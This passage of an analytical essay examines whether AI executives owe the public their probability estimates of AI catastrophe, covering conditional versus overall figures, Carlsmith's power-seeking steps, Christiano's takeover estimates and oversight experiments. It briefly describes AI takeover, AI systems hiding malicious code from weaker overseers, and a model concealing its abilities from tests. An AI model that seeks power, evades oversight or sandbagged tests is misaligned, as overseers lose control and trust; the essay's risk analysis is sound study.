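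Anthropic's ratings are still much better than an executive's "very low" in a corridor, because a reader who doubts a rating can examine the arguments behind it in the 186-page August report. She may learn more from those arguments than from a percentage given without reasons.

### When a vague word is the honest one

Some beliefs are vague, as defenders of imprecise credences argue, and anyone who holds one would misreport it by saying "7%". People have long used ordinary words to express such beliefs.

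The usual words for risk don't suit a very uncertain estimate. Suppose an executive thinks the risk could be anything from 0.1% to 40%. Neither "very low" nor "a serious danger" fits that whole range. He could give the range, or he could say without numbers that he can't tell whether the danger is tiny or almost as likely as not. Both answers are vague, but they show how unsure he is. If he says only "very low", the listener can't tell whether he has a narrow range in mind or a wide one.

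Vague words are enough when any real chance of harm would justify the same action. If a government would draw up an emergency plan whether the risk was one in a thousand or one in five, it only needs to know that the danger is real. Kent wanted analysts to use "possible" to convey just that. People need more precision when the right action depends on the size of the risk, as it does for anyone deciding how much delay or expense to accept to make AI safer.

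An executive who dislikes numbers can also compare risks. Ibrahim signed a sentence that listed AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and she could say, without giving percentages, which of the three she thinks is most likely to end humanity.

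## One overall number or several conditional ones

On the weekend of 12 September 2026, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, and what percentage chance he gave it. Amodei had told Axios 25% a year earlier, for a more loosely defined outcome, but this time he didn't give a number. Hassabis and Altman had declined to give one because they thought nobody could know the odds, while Amodei objected that a single figure describes them poorly.

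The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong* quotes his answer. He said he used to give "unconditional probabilities" because they were an easy way to say there was some chance of things going wrong, though not a very high one. But he said "a 10% chance" sounds like a roll of the dice, and he now finds it more illuminating to ask which paths lead to good outcomes and which to bad ones. He thinks the chance of something going wrong is very low if people take the right paths, but could be higher than 10% if they take the wrong ones.

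He was asking for conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of an outcome if something else happens, such as the companies agreeing to slow down. His answer contains three objections to an overall figure. The first is that people's decisions can change the odds on AI, unlike the odds on a pair of dice. The second is that Amodei is one of the people deciding. The third, which he only implies when he asks people to focus on "our agency", is that a published forecast might influence the decisions it is about.

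His answer would be empty if a "right path" only meant one on which things go well, because the risk on it would then be low by definition. He did describe the path a little, saying that the companies, and later countries, would work together on the pace of development. He also said that going too slowly would leave the wrong people in charge of the technology and make things very likely to go wrong, so development can be too slow as well as too fast. A more useful description would let an observer recognise the path before knowing how it ended, for example "the leading American companies agree on a common limit by the end of 2027".

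### Adding up the paths

Anyone who has a probability for each path, and a probability of catastrophe on each, also has an overall probability:

*P*(catastrophe) = the sum, over all paths, of *P*(path) × *P*(catastrophe given that path)

The paths mustn't overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. Suppose an executive sees only two paths, a careful one with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a race with a 45% risk. If he thinks the careful path has a 60% chance of happening, his overall probability of catastrophe is 0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 45%, or 19.2%. If he gives the careful path only a 40% chance, his overall probability is 27.8%.

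An executive who publishes only the 2% and the 45% could hold any overall estimate in that range. Two executives could agree on both figures and still have overall estimates of 5% and 40%, because one thinks a race is about 7% likely and the other about 88%. They would disagree about whether their rivals will cooperate, which is probably the argument a listener would most like to hear.

Amodei gave his conditional estimates in words, which leaves even more room for interpretation. "Very low" could be 0.01% or 4%, and "even higher than that" could be 12% or 90%. But he did hint at how likely the good path is when he told Cooper that the later steps of his plan for slowing down would be harder than the first, and that "we may not succeed". So he seems to have at least a rough opinion about both halves of the sum, and an interviewer could have asked him for it.

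An overall figure alone has the opposite fault, because someone who hears only the total can't tell whether anything can be done to lower the risk. A total of 19.2% could come from the 2% and 45% above, or from a risk of 19.2% on both paths, in which case slowing down would make no difference. This ambiguity is the best reason for Amodei's approach.

### Whether choices take the total away

An event can depend on choices and still have an overall probability. Forecasters give probabilities for election results every year, although those results consist entirely of people's choices. Motor insurers price the risk of a crash, although it depends on how fast their customers decide to drive.

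A few dozen executives and officials may be harder to predict than millions of voters and drivers, because individual quirks don't average out in such a small group. That is a fair reason to trust the estimate less. But people also forecast whether a particular president will sign a bill, and they don't think his freedom to refuse makes the question meaningless.

How useful the overall number is depends on who is using it. A senator voting on a limit to AI training needs the conditional numbers to judge how much the limit would reduce the risk. A man deciding how much to save for retirement can do almost nothing to change how AI is developed, so he needs the overall number to judge how likely he is to be alive to retire.

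### Probabilities for one's own acts

Some philosophers think that a person can't assign a probability to a choice she is still making. Wolfgang Spohn argued in 1977 that an adequate theory of decision shouldn't include a person's probabilities for the acts she is choosing between. To work out which act is best, she needs to know what would probably follow from each one, not how likely she is to perform it. Isaac Levi took a similar view, which philosophers summarise as "deliberation crowds out prediction".

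One argument for this uses bets. Suppose Amodei is deciding whether Anthropic will delay its next model, and someone offers him a ticket that pays $100 if it does. The ticket is worth $100 to him if he is going to delay the model and nothing if he isn't, so the price he accepts would reveal his decision rather than a degree of belief about it. A large enough prize might even change the decision.

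Levi also worried about people who are certain they will choose rationally. Once such a person knows which option is best, she must give the others a probability of zero. But Levi thought an option she is certain not to take is no longer open to her, so she would have nothing left to decide.

Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that the trouble with the bets shows only that bets are a bad way to measure such probabilities. Bets on human extinction fail too, but that doesn't show that nobody has an opinion about it. James Joyce, the philosopher who defends imprecise credences, argued against Levi that a person who is deliberating can have beliefs about what she will do and revise them as she goes. She may be entitled to believe that she will delay the model, partly because believing it helps to make it true. Alan Hájek sided with the critics in his 2016 paper *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*.

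The critics are probably right, since most people have wondered, halfway through a decision, which way they would go.

Even if Levi and Spohn are right, their restriction covers only the act a person is deciding on. While Amodei is deciding whether Anthropic will delay its next model, he would be excused from predicting whether it will. He could still predict what OpenAI, Congress and the Chinese government will do, and other people could still predict his decision.

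He could also respect the restriction by giving two totals. Suppose he thinks the careful path has a 70% chance if Anthropic slows down and a 40% chance if it doesn't. With the same risks of 2% and 45%, his overall probability of catastrophe is 14.9% if Anthropic slows down and 27.8% if it doesn't. Listeners can then judge how likely Anthropic is to slow down. They also learn that he thinks his company's decision changes the risk by about 13 percentage points.

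### When the forecast changes the outcome

Sundar Pichai expects people to work harder to prevent a catastrophe if they learn that it is likely. If he is right, an executive who announces a high estimate could lower the risk and make the estimate wrong. Suppose the careful path has a 40% chance before the executive speaks, and each percentage point of risk he announces raises that chance by one point. If he announces his total of 27.8%, the chance of the careful path rises to 67.8% and the risk falls to about 15.8%, so his estimate becomes much too high.

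He could instead look for a figure that stays correct after people react to it. If he announces a risk of *x*, the careful path has a probability of 0.4 + *x*, and the risk is 0.45 − 0.43 × (0.4 + *x*). Setting this equal to *x* gives a risk of about 19.4%, with a 59.4% chance of the careful path. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that such a forecast exists under fairly general conditions, mainly that a small change in the forecast never causes a sudden jump in the reaction.

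No executive can predict the public's reaction to his estimate well enough to account for it in the number. A frightening figure might even make a race more likely, if a government took it as proof of how powerful the technology is. But an executive can say that his estimate assumes nobody changes course because of it, just as a doctor tells a smoker his chance of lung cancer if he keeps smoking.

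### Slowing down because of danger

Conditional figures can mislead too, because people may slow down only when they have seen something alarming. Suppose there are 1,000 possible futures, and AI is hard to control in 500 of them and easy to control in the other 500.

| | Risk if people slow down | Risk if they race |
|---|---|---|
| AI is hard to control | 20% | 60% |
| AI is easy to control | 0% | 2% |

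Slowing down is safer in both the hard and the easy futures. But suppose frightening accidents persuade people to slow down in 400 of the hard futures and only 100 of the easy ones. Catastrophe then follows in 80 of the 500 futures where people slow down (16%) and in 68 of the 500 where they race (13.6%). Someone who compared these two conditional probabilities would conclude that racing is safer.

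The risk would be 10% if people slowed down in all 1,000 futures and 31% if they raced in all of them. A government deciding what to do needs these figures. Amodei was talking about what people should choose, so he presumably meant this second kind of figure. An executive who says "if we slow down" should make clear whether he means the effect of deciding to slow down or the futures in which people happen to do it.

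### A coin flip on the fastest path

Paul Christiano, who helped invent a method for training chatbots on human feedback, has given both overall and conditional figures. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that appoints OpenAI's board, and he serves on the foundation's safety and security committee. He helps oversee the company, though he isn't an executive.

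Christiano's *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* (2026) puts the overall risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within one year and 15% within three. He explained that the numbers expressed his subjective beliefs and roughly how big he thought the problem was, and that he had no model that could produce precise or stable estimates.

He gave the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto on 9 November. The transcript, in Christiano and Wiblin's *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), begins with his claim that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people can no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. He thinks many people would probably die, but he doesn't equate a takeover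 with extinction.

Christiano then granted most of what the executives say when they decline to answer. He said that there was no quantitative model or reference class, that any number was somebody's subjective opinion, and that the risk depended on what people do. But he still estimated that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be "something like a coin flip". He hopes the actual probability is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go that fast, but he thinks it remains exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

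Together, his two figures suggest how likely he thinks the fastest trajectory is. If the risk is 50% on that trajectory and 15% overall, the trajectory can't have more than a 30% chance, since 0.3 × 50% already makes 15%. If the other trajectories carry a 5% risk, the fastest one has about a 22% chance. This estimate is rough because he gave the figures two months apart and didn't attach a deadline to the 50% figure.

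He was less definite later that month. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the risk over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly more than 10% if developers go full speed ahead. He may have become more worried since September, when he said 4%, but 4% was already proportionally closer to 10% (2.5 times as large) than to 1% (a quarter as large).

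In his second lecture, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), he said that over two months he had raised his estimate of the chance that AI progress would accelerate in a sustained way from 50% to around two-thirds, based on evidence he didn't much trust. If all the risk came from such an acceleration and nothing else had changed, his 4% would have risen to about 5.3%. A listener can ask him why he now thinks acceleration is more likely, which she couldn't do if he had only given a new total.

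Conditions are easily lost when people repeat a figure. Infobae kept Christiano's condition, but El Diario de Sonora's *Miembro de la junta de OpenAI advierte que un accidente de IA* (2026) left out the fastest trajectory and reported that he had compared the probability of a takeover in the coming years to a coin toss. Even Rob Wiblin, introducing the lectures on his own podcast, first gave the risk as perhaps 50% without significant additional precautions, but had dropped the condition by the end of the sentence, when he talked about driving the risk "down from 50%". Amodei refused to give a number, yet the headline of IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI* still added a threat to humanity "this decade", although none of his quoted answers mentions a date. An executive could guard against this by always giving the conditional figure and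 the total together, as in "50% if we race, 15% overall", so that readers can see that 50% isn't the total.

### Six steps to a catastrophe

A forecaster can divide one route to catastrophe into steps instead of dividing the future into paths. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimated the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

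| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can affordably build highly capable AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
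| That amounts to an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates for the six steps gives about 5%. A critic who thinks that is too high or too low can say which step is wrong. But in 2022 Carlsmith raised his total to more than 10% without giving new figures for the steps at the time. He could have reached roughly 10% by doubling the third step to 80%, or by raising each of the first five by about 15% of its value. Readers couldn't tell whether he had become more pessimistic about the technology or about how people would respond to it.

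The number of steps also affects the total. Suppose a forecaster tends to say "about 60%" whenever she is unsure. With six steps she gets a total of about 5%, and with three she gets about 22%. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People forget that the probability of each step should assume all the earlier ones have happened, and that a world where four things have already gone wrong is probably one where the fifth is likely. A forecaster who gave correct conditional probabilities would get the same total with three steps as with six.

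Forecasters also have to choose how to combine their estimates, and the prize-contest essay's 1.6% estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI depends heavily on that choice. Its author asked 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk for probabilities on steps adapted from Carlsmith's. Multiplying the typical answers gave 18.7%. The author then had a computer pick one person's answer at random for each step, multiply the answers, and repeat this 5,000 times. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about one in twenty were 50% or higher.

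The 1.6% comes from the geometric mean of the odds in those results. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the geometric mean of two odds is the square root of their product. Suppose a forecaster thinks the risk is equally likely to be 50% or 0.1%. The odds are 1 and 1/999, and their geometric mean is about 0.032, which corresponds to a probability of about 3%.

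But in 2,000 situations like hers, 1,000 would have a 50% risk and produce 500 catastrophes, and the other 1,000 would produce one. The total is 501, or about 25%. If the simulated results stand for different ways the world might be, the right overall probability is therefore their ordinary average, which follows from the same formula that adds up the paths. Some forecasters defend the geometric mean for combining different people's opinions, but most of the simulated results mixed several people's answers into a number that none of them had given as an opinion.

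The random mixing also assumes that the steps are unrelated. Someone who expects AI to be hard to align may also expect it to be hard to contain, and picking the two answers from different people breaks that link. The author acknowledged this weakness. The author also made smaller choices, such as changing answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, because the method can't handle certainty.

The survey also asked people directly for their overall estimate, and their answers roughly matched the product of the probabilities they gave for each step. So most of them would presumably not have recognised 1.6% as their view. An executive who publishes his probabilities for each step can make the same check by also stating his overall estimate and explaining any gap between it and their product.

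## What would be owed, and to whom

An executive can have a meaningful estimate of the odds of catastrophe without owing it to anyone. Executives also have meaningful opinions about which rivals will go bankrupt and which of their directors should retire, and the public has no claim to hear those. Anyone who thinks executives owe the public their estimates of catastrophe has to explain how those estimates differ from these other opinions.

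The argument from uncertainty has a gap in the same place. Its last premise, that nobody owes the public a misleading statement, doesn't cover every duty of an executive who talks to journalists. Some of those duties hold however unreliable his estimate is.

### Four duties

The least demanding duty is not to lie. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), the philosopher Bernard Williams distinguished sincerity (saying what one believes) from accuracy (taking trouble to believe what is true). A statement can be sincere even if the belief behind it is unreliable. If an executive believes the risk is 10% because of a dream, he lies if he says it is 1% or that he has no opinion.

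An executive can also mislead people with true statements by leaving something out. Suppose he puts the risk of catastrophe by 2035 at 20% and tells an interviewer only that his company's present models are safe. He knows she will think he is relaxed about AI. He has misled her about his own opinion even if the 20% is worthless as a forecast. Whether he has also misled her about AI depends on how reliable the 20% is. The duty not to mislead by omission applies mainly once he has raised the subject. He gives no impression about extinction if he discusses only quarterly sales, but he does if he talks for an hour about the future of AI and never mentions the danger.

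A duty to answer when asked is more demanding, because refusing to answer is usually neither a lie nor misleading. It requires the estimate to be of some use to the person asking, which isn't a high standard. A senator can use an answer like "somewhere between 1% and 30%, and I don't trust it much" because it rules out a risk of one in a million. The answer needn't be a number. Amodei declined to give Anderson Cooper a percentage, but he said of Coxon, according to IBTimes Australia, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." A legislative committee has a better claim to a full answer than a reporter in a corridor, and an executive's own staff may also have a good claim, since they are helping to build the AI.

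The hardest claim to defend is that an executive should share his estimate when nobody has asked. People have limited attention, and somebody who announces every worry wastes it. How reliable the estimate has to be before he should share it depends on how much harm a warning could prevent, how much people would have to give up to act on it, and whether they have already heard it.

### What Amodei called lying

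In September 2026, CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* quoted Amodei as saying that "for too long the industry lied to people" about the risks of AI. Infobae's *Durante demasiado tiempo la industria le mintió a la gente* (2026) reports that the interviewer, Jo Ling Kent, had asked him for a message to somebody who uses a chatbot at home and is afraid. He said that too much of the industry had tried to present the technology as positively as possible, but that Anthropic never had.

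"Lied" may be too strong, because a person lies only if he believes something other than what he says, and Amodei doesn't identify anyone who did in his published remarks. Altman, Hassabis and Musk have all warned of extreme danger in public. When LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist, he called worries about extinction "complete B.S.", but he seems to have meant it. Making a dangerous product sound as good as possible more often misleads by omission.

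Leaders who denied a danger they believed in would be lying. Coxon comes close to accusing executives of this when he says they choose sensible phrases for the press and express fear in private. His former colleague Samuel Marks gave the accusation some support in a post quoted in TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, a New York Times report, describes messages in an Anthropic company chat after Coxon resigned. One employee wrote, "It's what we've all been saying," and another wrote that Coxon "took the group chat public". So staff spoke more freely among themselves than outside, as they do at most companies. None of this shows that an executive gave one estimate at work and another on television.

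Amodei gave CBS News much the same conditional answer he gave CNN, except that he called the risk "very high" if companies build AI in the wrong way. He didn't say whether he expects them to, which isn't a lie but leaves out what a frightened chatbot user would most want to know.

### A claim on the number

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2003 that everyone has a prima facie right not to be put at risk of harm by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. An absolute right would forbid driving, so Hansson allows people to expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, for example, but the system lets them all travel.

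AI companies may be exposing everyone alive to a risk, including people who never use their products. To justify this under Hansson's test, they would have to show that the arrangement is fair and works to each person's advantage, which nobody can judge without knowing roughly how large the risk is. In 2007 Hansson and Hélène Hermansson published seven questions to ask about any risk. One is whether the people exposed have access to all relevant information about it. Another is whether the decision-maker benefits from exposing them, as the head of an AI company does.

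The same risk can be worth taking for one person and terrible for another. Suppose that AI either goes well and gives everyone ten extra years of life, or goes badly and kills everyone at once. An 80-year-old could otherwise expect to live nine more years, and an eight-year-old could expect to live 75. The table shows how many years each would gain or lose on average.

| Chance of catastrophe | 80-year-old | Eight-year-old |
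|---|---|---|
| 2% | +9.6 years | +8.3 years |
| 10% | +8.1 years | +1.5 years |
| 20% | +6.2 years | −7 years |

The bargain stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 12% for the eight-year-old and about 53% for the 80-year-old. Most people care about more than their own remaining years, but the example shows why somebody might object to an executive who considers the risk acceptable and won't say how large he thinks it is.

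The case for disclosing executives' estimates doesn't depend on their being good forecasters, because an executive's estimate is one of his reasons for a decision that affects the public. An executive who goes ahead believing there is a 20% chance of killing people treats them very differently from one who sincerely puts the chance at 0.1%. People could reasonably resent the first executive's decision even if AI turned out to be harmless.

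One objection is that Hansson and Hermansson asked for information about the risk, and an executive's hunch may contain little of it. People who live beside a chemical plant need to know what is in the tanks more than they need to know how the manager feels. This objection is good if the neighbours want to estimate the danger, but weaker if they want to know whether the manager is knowingly risking their lives.

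### Reasons instead of a figure

Others would rather have the executive's reasons, because a bare figure can't justify a policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think a state shouldn't restrict people based on guesses those people can reasonably reject. Suppose two executives both say 10%, but one fears that terrorists will use AI to make a weapon and the other fears that AI systems will escape human control. A legislator who has heard only the figures doesn't know which law to write, because the first danger calls for limits on who can use the most capable models and the second calls for limits on training them. Limiting use wouldn't be enough in the second case, since a system might escape before anyone outside the company has used it.

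Reasons are also useful when the speaker is unreliable. A listener should heavily discount a 10% estimate from somebody with a bad record, but she can still judge his argument on its merits.

But an executive can mislead people by giving reasons without saying how much weight he puts on them. He could accurately describe eight dangers and five safeguards and not mention that he expects the safeguards to fail. And some reasons shouldn't be public. If he is worried because one of his models gave testers a workable plan for a weapon, he should show the plan only to a few officials. In that case his estimate may be the most informative thing he can safely tell everyone else.

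### An assessment that outsiders can check

A third view is that executives don't owe the public their personal estimates, because the danger would remain if a chief executive left. On this view, the company should instead publish an assessment that outsiders can check. Amodei told CBS News that Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent access to its models, and he compared the evaluators to food inspectors. Food inspectors test the food and don't rely on the factory owner's opinion of its safety. When Kent objected that no inspector could keep up with AI, Amodei answered, according to Infobae, that the evaluators could report how fast they can follow it, which could help set a speed limit.

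Britain has required something similar for oil platforms since the 1990s. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, the government required each operator to write a safety case, a document that identifies the major hazards and explains how the operator controls them. The regulator has to accept it before the platform can operate. An engineer who thinks the operator has underestimated a hazard can point to the relevant page, which she couldn't do if the chief executive had only shared a personal sense of how safe the platform was.

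The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, has evidence that leaders' words are a poor substitute for such checks. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that the reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI don't match how these companies behave commercially or which laws they support. But the institute also finds that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and a clear account of who decides. And outsiders can check only what a company lets them see. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic refused to submit a recent model, Mythos 5.1, to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release.

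A safety case also covers one platform, whereas the p(doom) question is about where the whole industry is heading. A company's assessment of its present models doesn't cover that, but the chief executive's opinion on it probably affects the company's plans for years ahead. If the assessment put the risk at 1% and the chief executive who approved it thought the real figure was 20%, its readers would surely want to know, however good the assessment was.

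### A hunch, a blank and a denial

Suppose a builder has a hunch that a new bridge has a 5% chance of failing within a year, but she can't explain it. A failure would kill 40 people, and an inspection that would find any fault costs $200,000. Even if she overestimates the danger tenfold, the chance is 0.5% and the expected number of deaths is 0.2. The inspection would then cost an average of $1 million per death prevented, and the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at over $13 million. She should speak up without being asked, even though her estimate is poor and she can't give reasons for it, but she should tell the owner and the inspectors first because they can examine the bridge.

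The engineer William LeMessurier faced a real case of this kind, though he had calculations rather than a hunch. In 1978 he concluded that Citicorp Center, a 59-storey tower in Manhattan whose frame he had designed, could collapse in a storm as strong as New York gets about once every 16 years. He told the owner and the city, and welders strengthened the joints at night. Most people learned about it in 1995, from *The New Yorker*. In 2019 engineers published an analysis suggesting that the diagonal winds he feared would have strained the frame less than he thought.

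LeMessurier was right to volunteer his estimate, even if it was too high. It is less clear whether the people who worked in and around the tower should also have heard it. On Hansson's view, they had a strong claim to hear it, since they could have stayed away on windy days and nobody gave them the choice.

When the engineer William LeMessurier discovered in 1978 that the Citicorp tower in New York could collapse in a strong wind, he told a small circle of people who could get its joints welded. An AI executive who is worried about AI has no comparable repair to arrange, and no inspector can determine whether he is right. Governments could act on his warning, but they answer to voters, so he has less reason than LeMessurier to confine it to a small circle.

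An executive with no settled belief shouldn't make up a number. He can honestly say that he hasn't worked out what he thinks, but he may owe more than that. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who suspects that his old ship isn't fit to sail. The man talks himself out of his doubts, sincerely wishes the passengers well, and collects the insurance when the ship sinks. Clifford thought he was guilty of their deaths because he had no right to believe the ship was safe on the evidence he had, and that he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely.

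An executive who has avoided forming an opinion for years isn't much better than the shipowner. He owes people the effort of forming one. Asking for his estimate would achieve little, but asking for his reasons, or for a company assessment, might force him to make that effort.

Finally, suppose an executive assumes a 15% risk when he decides how much to spend on safety, but tells journalists that he has no figure. He is lying, even if the figure is a poor one. He could have said that he doesn't discuss his estimate. Someone who thinks executives owe the public only a company assessment should condemn him too, because a figure that determines the safety budget belongs in that assessment. He might have an innocent explanation, for example that his planners tried 1%, 15% and 40% to see how the budget would change and nobody believes any of them. No public evidence shows that a named executive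 has done this, and Coxon accused people of hiding fear rather than a figure.

### Six percent or ten

Altman told Shontell in September that whether the risk was "10 or eight or six", the responsibility was the same. A reader commenting on Hanania's article goes further and claims that risks of 2% and 17% justify very similar policies, since either should be reduced by a few orders of magnitude.

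This is true of some decisions. If nobody should run a risk above 1%, then 6% and 10% are both too high. But suppose a year's delay would reduce the risk by a tenth, and is worthwhile only if it removes at least 0.8 percentage points. The delay is then worthwhile if the risk is 10%, because it removes one point, but not if the risk is 6%, because it removes only 0.6 points. The eight-year-old in the table would also care a good deal about the difference between 2% and 17%.

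Even if Altman is right, his reply supports a smaller disclosure. If every figure above some level requires the same conduct, people need to know whether his estimate is above that level. An interviewer could ask, "Do you think there is more than a 1% chance that AI kills everyone by 2040?" He could answer yes or no, or say he can't tell.

The answer can be trustworthy even when the estimate is rough. If an executive's best guess is 10% and he thinks he could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction, his range is 2% to 50%, so he can say the risk is above 1%. If his best guess is 1.5%, the same uncertainty gives him a range of 0.3% to 7.5%, so he should say he can't tell. Listeners would still learn that he can't rule out a risk above 1%.

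An executive who says whether his estimate is above a certain level shouldn't choose that level himself, because he could choose one that makes him look good. He could use one from another industry. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people was above one in 5,000 per year. Over ten years, that comes to about 0.2%. An executive could say whether he thinks the risk of AI killing everyone in the next ten years is above 0.2%. If he does, he is accepting a higher chance of everyone dying than the regulator proposed to tolerate for an industrial accident killing 50 people.

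An interviewer could also ask about 0.1%, 5% and 20%, and an executive who answered every time would end up giving a range. He might reasonably stop after two questions, but he couldn't complain that any single question required false precision.

### Altman's July and September answers

In July, Altman gave TMZ an estimate of "very low" but no figure. In September, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* (2026), he said it was "unacceptable" to run a risk of about 10% that everyone dies by the end of the decade, and that he wanted to ensure nobody takes a risk "anywhere close to that". This time he gave a figure, an outcome and a date, but as a limit on the risk people should take rather than an estimate of the risk they are taking.

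Prothom Alo's *OpenAI's Altman won't do IPO this year, calls AI extinction risk “unacceptable”* (2026) also quotes Altman's belief that people can avoid taking such risks, but that is a statement about what is possible. Mint comes closest to reporting a disclosure, paraphrasing Altman as adding that OpenAI has not taken such a risk and would not do so.

If that paraphrase is accurate, Altman thinks OpenAI's own conduct carries less than a 10% risk of killing everyone by the end of the decade. His answer doesn't cover other companies or the 2030s. If five companies each ran a separate 3% risk, far enough below 10% to satisfy him, together they would create a risk of about 14%. A risk below 10% can also still be very high. An estimate of 3% would be consistent with everything he said in September, and it implies 240 million expected deaths.

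He also said he didn't know how anyone could estimate the risk. That is consistent with a claim that it is below 10%, since he may know an upper limit without knowing the odds, like the people betting on Ellsberg's urn. But if he can give an upper limit, he could have given TMZ one in July, when he refused to give even a range.

Shontell reports his view that no gamble with humanity is OK. Taken literally, this would forbid him to build anything with even a "very low" chance of wiping people out. He presumably has a threshold below which a risk doesn't count as a gamble, and an interviewer could ask him what it is.

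### Grades, and a constant named after a physicist

The Future of Life Institute already grades companies partly on what their leaders say about extreme risks. Its index has 37 indicators in six areas, and "Extreme-Risk Transparency & Engagement" is one of the ten indicators under Information Sharing. The seven reviewers grade each area as a whole, so no company gets a separate grade for candour. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic got a B+ for Information Sharing, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D.

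The evidence sheet for the previous edition suggests that the reviewers mainly look at whether leaders volunteer warnings. In it, the Future of Life Institute says Anthropic's leaders raise extreme risks regularly and proactively, OpenAI's sometimes, and Meta's rarely. The institute doesn't ask for a number there, though it notes that Musk gave one at a Saudi summit in 2024, a "10-20% chance AI goes bad".

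Rewarding leaders for frequent warnings makes sense if the danger is real, but it treats a sincere optimist the same as somebody who is hiding his fears. The sheet lists LeCun's "complete B.S." as part of Meta's record, although he was apparently saying what he believed. The same area includes an indicator for endorsing the institute's October 2025 statement, which calls for a prohibition on superintelligence. A company could therefore lose marks for opposing a ban even if it were entirely frank about the danger.

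One of the reviewers, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, welcomes the recent talk of slowing down. But he complains in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute that chief executives are "still not telling people how urgent the risk is".

In May 2025, *The Guardian* reported that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, had called on AI companies to calculate the probability that people will lose control of a superintelligent AI. He named this probability the Compton constant and put it at 90%. He said it wasn't enough for companies to feel good about their chances. He thought that if several companies agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for international safety rules.

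Tegmark and three MIT students had also published *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), which shows what part of such a calculation might look like. They studied games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one, for example by looking for malicious code the stronger one has hidden. They measured strength on the chess Elo scale, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points in eleven games. With a 400-point gap, they estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 14% of the time in each of the other three.

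Other researchers can repeat those measurements and dispute them. But somebody has to judge how closely the games resemble the real task, and what other safeguards a company would have, before the results can be turned into a probability of losing control. A published Compton constant would therefore be partly a personal probability. That is a reason to publish the measurements and the judgment separately, so critics can accept one and reject the other.

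The constant is named after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who led the American project to build the atomic bomb. The scientists had considered whether the explosion might set off a reaction that burned up the atmosphere. The public heard about this in 1959, fourteen years after the test, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. He told her that he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the physics, maintained that such a reaction had never been possible, so there may never have been a probability of that kind. But by Compton's account, he chose a limit in advance and then found out whether the risk exceeded it.

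### A statement an executive could make

An executive who wanted to give the public a hedged number might say something like this (the figures are invented):

> I think there's a 2% to 20% chance that AI kills most people on Earth before the end of 2040. If I had to give a single figure, I'd say 8%, which allows for some chance that the leading companies agree to slow down. If they all race, I'd say 15%. This is my own judgment, and my company hasn't calculated it. I'm worried because we can't reliably tell what a system much more capable than us is trying to do, and because competition leaves us too little time to find out. I don't go higher because we've caught most of the failures in our present models early. If we found that a model had been hiding its abilities from our tests for months, I'd go up to about 25%. If we get through the next two years of careful testing without finding that,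 I'd come down to about 4%. I'll publish a new figure when my opinion changes.

The statement takes about a minute to read aloud, and most news reports would use only the first sentence, so the executive should put the outcome, the date and the range there. He could publish the whole statement alongside his company's risk assessment and give the test results behind it to outside evaluators, who can check whether most failures were caught early.

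The last paragraph also lets a listener check whether the executive's figures fit together. If he expects his estimate to move to either 25% or 4%, his present 8% should be the average of the two, weighted by how likely he thinks each is. This implies that he sees about a one-in-five chance of finding a model that hides its abilities, which would raise his estimate to 25%. An interviewer could ask him how likely he thinks that finding is. If he says about one in two, his present estimate should be about 14.5%.
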